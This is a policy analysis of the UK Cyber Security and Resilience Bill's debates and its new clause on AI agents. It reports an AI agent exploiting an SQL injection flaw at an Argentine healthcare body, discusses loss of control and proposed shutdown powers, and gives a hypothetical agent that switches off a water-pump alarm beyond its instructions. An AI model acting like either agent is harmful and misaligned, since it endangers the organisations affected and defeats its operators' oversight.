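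On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Johnson (2026) reported for CyberScoop in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap AI models. The software can search everything an organisation has connected to the internet for weaknesses and try to exploit them one after another. Some victims suffered outages, and others had their systems compromised.

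An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little skill this can take. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how to search. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and used an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a database.

NCSC officials said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. They also wrote that the AI tools gave attackers "no new capability", according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The tools work faster and more thoroughly than people, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. They are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything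 it had seen.

This evidence supports Jarvis's claim that AI was lowering the barrier to entry for attackers. It gives less support to his emphasis on zero-day flaws, because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses that their victims could have fixed. This pattern may not last. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

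### Did the Bill need the AI argument?

A supporter of the Bill can use the NCSC's findings to argue that baseline duties have become more valuable. An old password or an unpatched server might once have gone unnoticed for years. If an AI agent can find it in minutes, negligence is much more dangerous, and a regulator has more reason to intervene. The duties also address the right problem, because basic precautions still stop most of these attacks.

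The same findings suggest that the case for the Bill never depended on AI. Before Mythos, organisations already needed to patch their systems and hospitals relied on unregulated contractors. Martin reported that officials had completed the Bill's core provisions by 2022, under the previous government. Jarvis recommended the Bill to the Commons in December 2025 without mentioning AI.

These views are compatible, because the gaps in the existing rules were reason enough to legislate and AI has made closing them more urgent. Jarvis's warnings about AI therefore support acting quickly more than they support any particular clause.

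The Bill also seems too narrow to be the main response to AI. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that criminals would target companies "of every size, in every sector" and go where defences were weakest. Cheap automated attacks make small firms more attractive targets, but the Bill would not cover most of them. The government is relying on advice, discounts and the pledge for those firms.

The Bill's timing is also a problem. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Martin reported that the authorities are not expected to enforce the Bill until that year.

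## What did Parliament dispute, and how did AI come to be written into the Bill?

MPs and peers generally welcomed the Bill. They argued about how many organisations it should cover, how much ministers should be able to change without a new Act, and what it should do about hostile states and AI. The government got its way in the Commons but lost two votes in the Lords in October. As late as September it refused to single out AI in the Bill, but it later changed its position.

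### Which organisations should it cover?

Lincoln Jopp, a Conservative MP, asked in committee why the government had included some sectors and not others. He said the pandemic had already provided "a fairly good guide as to what is essential", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. Jopp generally preferred competition to regulation and wasn't asking ministers to add sectors. The comparison is awkward for the government because its pandemic list of critical workers included people who produce and sell food, a sector the Bill leaves out.

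Ministers replied that they would regulate only where they had to, meaning services whose failure would threaten daily life. A serious food shortage would also threaten daily life. The best defence of treating supermarkets differently from water companies is probably that shoppers can go to another supermarket if one fails, which a water company's customers can't do.

At report stage on 16 June, MPs debated several new clauses that would have widened the Bill. The table shows four of them, based on the text that Westminster Brief reproduces.

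| New clause | Who would come under the rules | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Makers of critical transport equipment, food producers, and large retailers of food and essential goods | For ministers to choose |
| 5 | Local authorities, for electoral registers and social care records | The Housing Secretary |
| 8 | Election services, such as electoral registers with more than 50,000 entries | The Electoral Commission |
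| 9 | Political parties with at least two MPs | The Housing Secretary |

MPs added none of these to the Bill. New clause 4 would have made the biggest difference to the economy. It would have forced ministers to add food retail within six months, whereas now they will be able to add it later if they choose. The clause would have covered Co-op, one of the hacked companies Jarvis cited. Narayan wrote to MPs on 14 July to explain why the government had left food out.

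New clause 9 was also flawed because it would have let a minister from the governing party inspect and fine rival parties, using the powers regulators have under the NIS Regulations.

MPs also questioned the size thresholds, because a technology company can serve many customers with few staff. Narayan conceded that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk but said regulators could designate smaller suppliers as critical, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the fourth committee sitting. That safeguard depends on regulators finding those suppliers before an attacker does. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed similar flexibility for data centres. Her amendment, in UK Parliament's August list, would have let Ofcom bring a data centre of any size into scope if an incident there was likely to significantly affect the economy or daily life.

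The Lords National Resilience Committee sided with the critics on 16 November. It said the Bill "would provide useful baseline requirements" but that "its scope is limited", and urged ministers to widen that scope and give regulators enough resources to enforce the Bill. Martin noted that many observers had made a similar complaint in January, because the Bill doesn't cover most of the public sector.

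Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of cyber services at the Government Cyber Unit, told the committee that the government and public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government's plans were not adequate to the threat. The committee concluded that the government "appears complacent". The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report and was already working across government and society to improve resilience.

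Brunton-Spall's evidence shows that public bodies need better security, but not that this Bill is the best way to get it. The government can give its own departments money and instructions without a regulator. That argument is weaker for councils, which have their own elected leaders and budgets.

### Should executives be personally liable?

New clause 10 would have required boards to approve their organisation's approach to cyber risk, check periodically that its security measures were proportionate, and take training. It said boards "may be held accountable" for failures but set no penalty. The EU's NIS2 directive gives boards similar duties. The clause would have turned part of Britain's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge into law.

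Baroness Morgan's amendment in the Lords went further by allowing regulators to fine senior executives. SC Media UK covered the proposal in *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*, but it wasn't one of the issues on which peers defeated the government.

Personal fines make most sense for a monopoly such as a water company, whose customers may end up paying a corporate fine. However, whether security measures are proportionate is a matter of judgement, and an executive could be fined for a decision that looked reasonable until the attack. Fear of a fine might also make some executives slower to report an incident, and the Bill depends on early reports.

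### How much should ministers be able to change later?

Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, asked Narayan what conversations he had had with the Technology Secretary about "guardrails on the extensive powers in this Bill". Narayan said they had spoken about the Bill, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness*.

Two Lords committees examined the Bill in July: the Constitution Committee, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether Bills give ministers too much power. Lord Clement-Jones followed up the second committee's recommendations with amendments, which appear in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026). The Bill lets ministers issue a code of practice and sets rules for consulting on it and putting it before Parliament, but it also lets them change those rules by regulation. Clement-Jones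 proposed deleting that power, along with another that lets ministers change what their periodic reports on the legislation must cover.

These powers matter more than they appear to, because they would let ministers loosen some of the checks on themselves. Parliament can reject regulations, but it can hardly ever amend them. The usual defence is that cyber threats change too quickly for Parliament to pass a new Act each time. That is a good reason to let ministers update technical requirements, but a poor one for letting them change how Parliament scrutinises a code.

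Clement-Jones also wanted at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers made regulations, unless the matter was urgent. Another of his amendments would have created a presumption that an organisation met its security duties if it complied with a recognised standard such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management internationally. A regulator could have overridden the presumption in a particular case. The amendment would have given companies more certainty, but a certificate may show only that an organisation has procedures, not that they work.

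Peers also thought that a report every five years was too infrequent. Clement-Jones and two others proposed every three years, and Lord Arbuthnot also proposed every two. If AI kept improving at the rate Kendall and Jarvis described in April, its capabilities would double fifteen times between five-yearly reports.

### Foreign powers and foreign technology

MPs voted on three amendments on 16 June, two of which concerned other countries. New clause 13 would have required a "Digital Sovereignty Strategy" on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. MPs rejected it by 255 votes to 77, according to MP Valerie Vaz's website.

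The strategy would have had to commit to prioritising British technology in regulated organisations' systems. This could have reduced the risk of a foreign government cutting off or spying on a service. But a British product isn't necessarily more secure than a foreign one, and the commitment could have led a hospital to choose a worse product.

New clause 14, which also failed, would have created a register of foreign powers that threatened critical systems. Ministers would have had to include any state that GCHQ had confirmed as a risk, even if the risk came from an affiliated group. In February, the Commons committee had voted 9 to 6 against an annual review of the same threats, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 3*.

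The register would have had little direct legal effect, because it was meant to inform ministers' use of their national security powers. It would mainly have made the government name the countries it was worried about. The National Resilience Committee wanted more openness of this kind, and said the government should "stop being squeamish" about telling the public what threats it faced. However, publishing a list strains diplomatic relations, and some organisations might assume that suppliers from unlisted countries were safe.

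In October, peers defeated the government on both the register and regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and sent the Bill back with their own amendments. The government opposed both proposals and has a large majority in the Commons, so MPs probably removed or rewrote at least one of them. The Lords will have to decide on 7 December whether to insist on their changes.

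### Early attempts to add AI

The Bill as introduced had no special rules for AI, but MPs tried to add some long before the government did. On 5 February, Spencer proposed that organisations deciding whether to report an incident should consider whether it involved a new kind of failure in systems based on machine learning. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) shows that this included failures whose impact had been "mitigated or prevented". Spencer was therefore asking for information about AI near misses eight months before the government said it wanted it too. His wording did not make it into the Bill.

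Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed something much more drastic in new clause 12, which appears on Parliament's website as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

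- Something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The result was a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before restarting. The minister would have had seven days to report to Parliament. If the government used its powers to close premises or turn off systems by force, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation.

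MPs debated the clause on 16 June but did not add it to the Bill. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers were still calling for an AI "kill switch" in September.

The Bill's existing powers may already partly provide a kill switch, since a national security direction under clause 43 could perhaps require a large data centre to turn off an AI system. Sobel's clause would have added preparation for a shutdown, which could be valuable because an operator that has never practised one might not manage it quickly.

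Shutting down a British data centre under the proposal would not stop a model running in another country. It could also cut off hospitals and banks that used the same building, so ministers might hesitate to order it. Kelly's article raised a different concern, that Britain would remain dependent on foreign technology even with a kill switch.

### Why the government changed its position

Peers returned to AI in Grand Committee. One proposal would have given the AI Security Institute powers over standards, inspection and enforcement. The institute now relies mostly on AI companies' cooperation. MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* reported that senior lawmakers thought the Bill did not deal with AI effectively.

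In September Baroness Lloyd refused to bring AI developers into the Bill's scope. She argued that regulating them would not stop hostile misuse and that the Bill was technology-neutral. Her first argument is strong when criminals use AI tools, because they can choose a model whose developer ignores British law. A hospital's security duties also apply whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Neither argument covers loss of control in much depth. Loss of control occurs when an AI agent acts beyond its instructions and its operator cannot adequately monitor or stop it. This can happen without a hostile person, and the agent may belong to an organisation the Bill is meant to protect. The agent's developer may be the only one able to explain its behaviour.

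Narayan (2026) addressed this danger in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October. He told MPs that the government was considering changes to the regime that would help people understand and guard against both AI cyber risks and loss of control. His examples were finding and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that spread across organisations, and learning from AI incidents. The government was also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

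Narayan's main reason was that AI agents were becoming more capable while people supervised them less. He also said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. In recent weeks, ministers had been talking to the companies and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. That suggests the government did not take this access for granted.

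The same statement also described AI's benefits for cyber defence, reporting that government teams in two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. Jarvis was Security Minister again by then, but he did not announce the change to the Bill. Narayan said the Security Minister would set out the government's approach to cyber security in the age of AI in the National Cyber Action Plan.

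### What the AI clause does

The government tabled its clause on AI agents on 19 October, and peers agreed to it on 26 October. Its stated aim, according to Telecompaper, is to understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described powers to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that don't comply.

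The Bill leaves the definition of an AI agent to later regulations. A narrow definition might exclude a system that needs a person to approve a few of its steps, while a broad one might include simple software that restarts a server when it crashes. Companies therefore can't yet tell exactly which of their products the clause will affect.

A hypothetical example shows the gap the government is trying to fill. Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to reduce the cost of running its pumps, and the agent switches off an alarm that keeps interrupting its work. If the water supply then fails, the company would have to report it even without the new clause, because the Bill's definition of an incident does not require an attacker. If an engineer notices in time that the alarm is off, there may be nothing to report, and other companies using the same agent may not hear about the problem. In either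 case, the company's regulator could question it, but the company might not know why the agent switched off the alarm. Powers to examine the agent and have its developer test it could help explain why.

### Does it reach AI companies anywhere in the world?

Smith claimed that the clause would give the government powers over AI companies "located anywhere in the world". She argued that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, for example, both the model and its developer could come under the Bill as critical suppliers.

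She is probably right that being based abroad would not protect a developer, but her example depends on a connection to a regulated organisation in Britain. The power would be unlikely to affect a foreign AI company that supplied no such organisation. This limit may make little practical difference to the largest developers, which have customers almost everywhere, but the power is still much narrower than a general power to regulate AI.

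Smith's argument is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An energy company could download a free model without dealing with its developer, so the developer might not count as a direct supplier, as the critical-supplier rules require. The model would also keep running if the developer's systems failed. Later regulations could still affect such developers, depending on how ministers write them.

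Smith also worried that regulation would delay British access to the best models. Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, and AI is increasingly important for defence as well as attack. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. These figures predate the clause, so they can't show its effect, but they make the concern reasonable, since a developer that dislikes British inspections could release its model elsewhere first.

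### Did Parliament have time to examine it?

Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause "quietly" at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving only one day for real scrutiny. "Quietly" is unfair, because a week before tabling the clause the government had announced its intentions in written statements to both Houses and in a press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

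The complaint about time is much stronger. Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government tabled the clause seven days later, and peers agreed to it a week after that. The clause therefore missed line-by-line scrutiny in both Houses, and the Delegated Powers Committee had already published its report on the Bill in July. By contrast, the government tabled its powers over technology suppliers in August, before Grand Committee began.

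MPs had another chance to consider the clause on 24 November, which Smith did not count, but they had to do so along with all the Lords' other changes. The government also plans to consult industry on the regulations. This may improve the details, but it gives Parliament less influence than a committee stage would have, because MPs and peers will probably have to accept or reject the definition of an AI agent as ministers write it.
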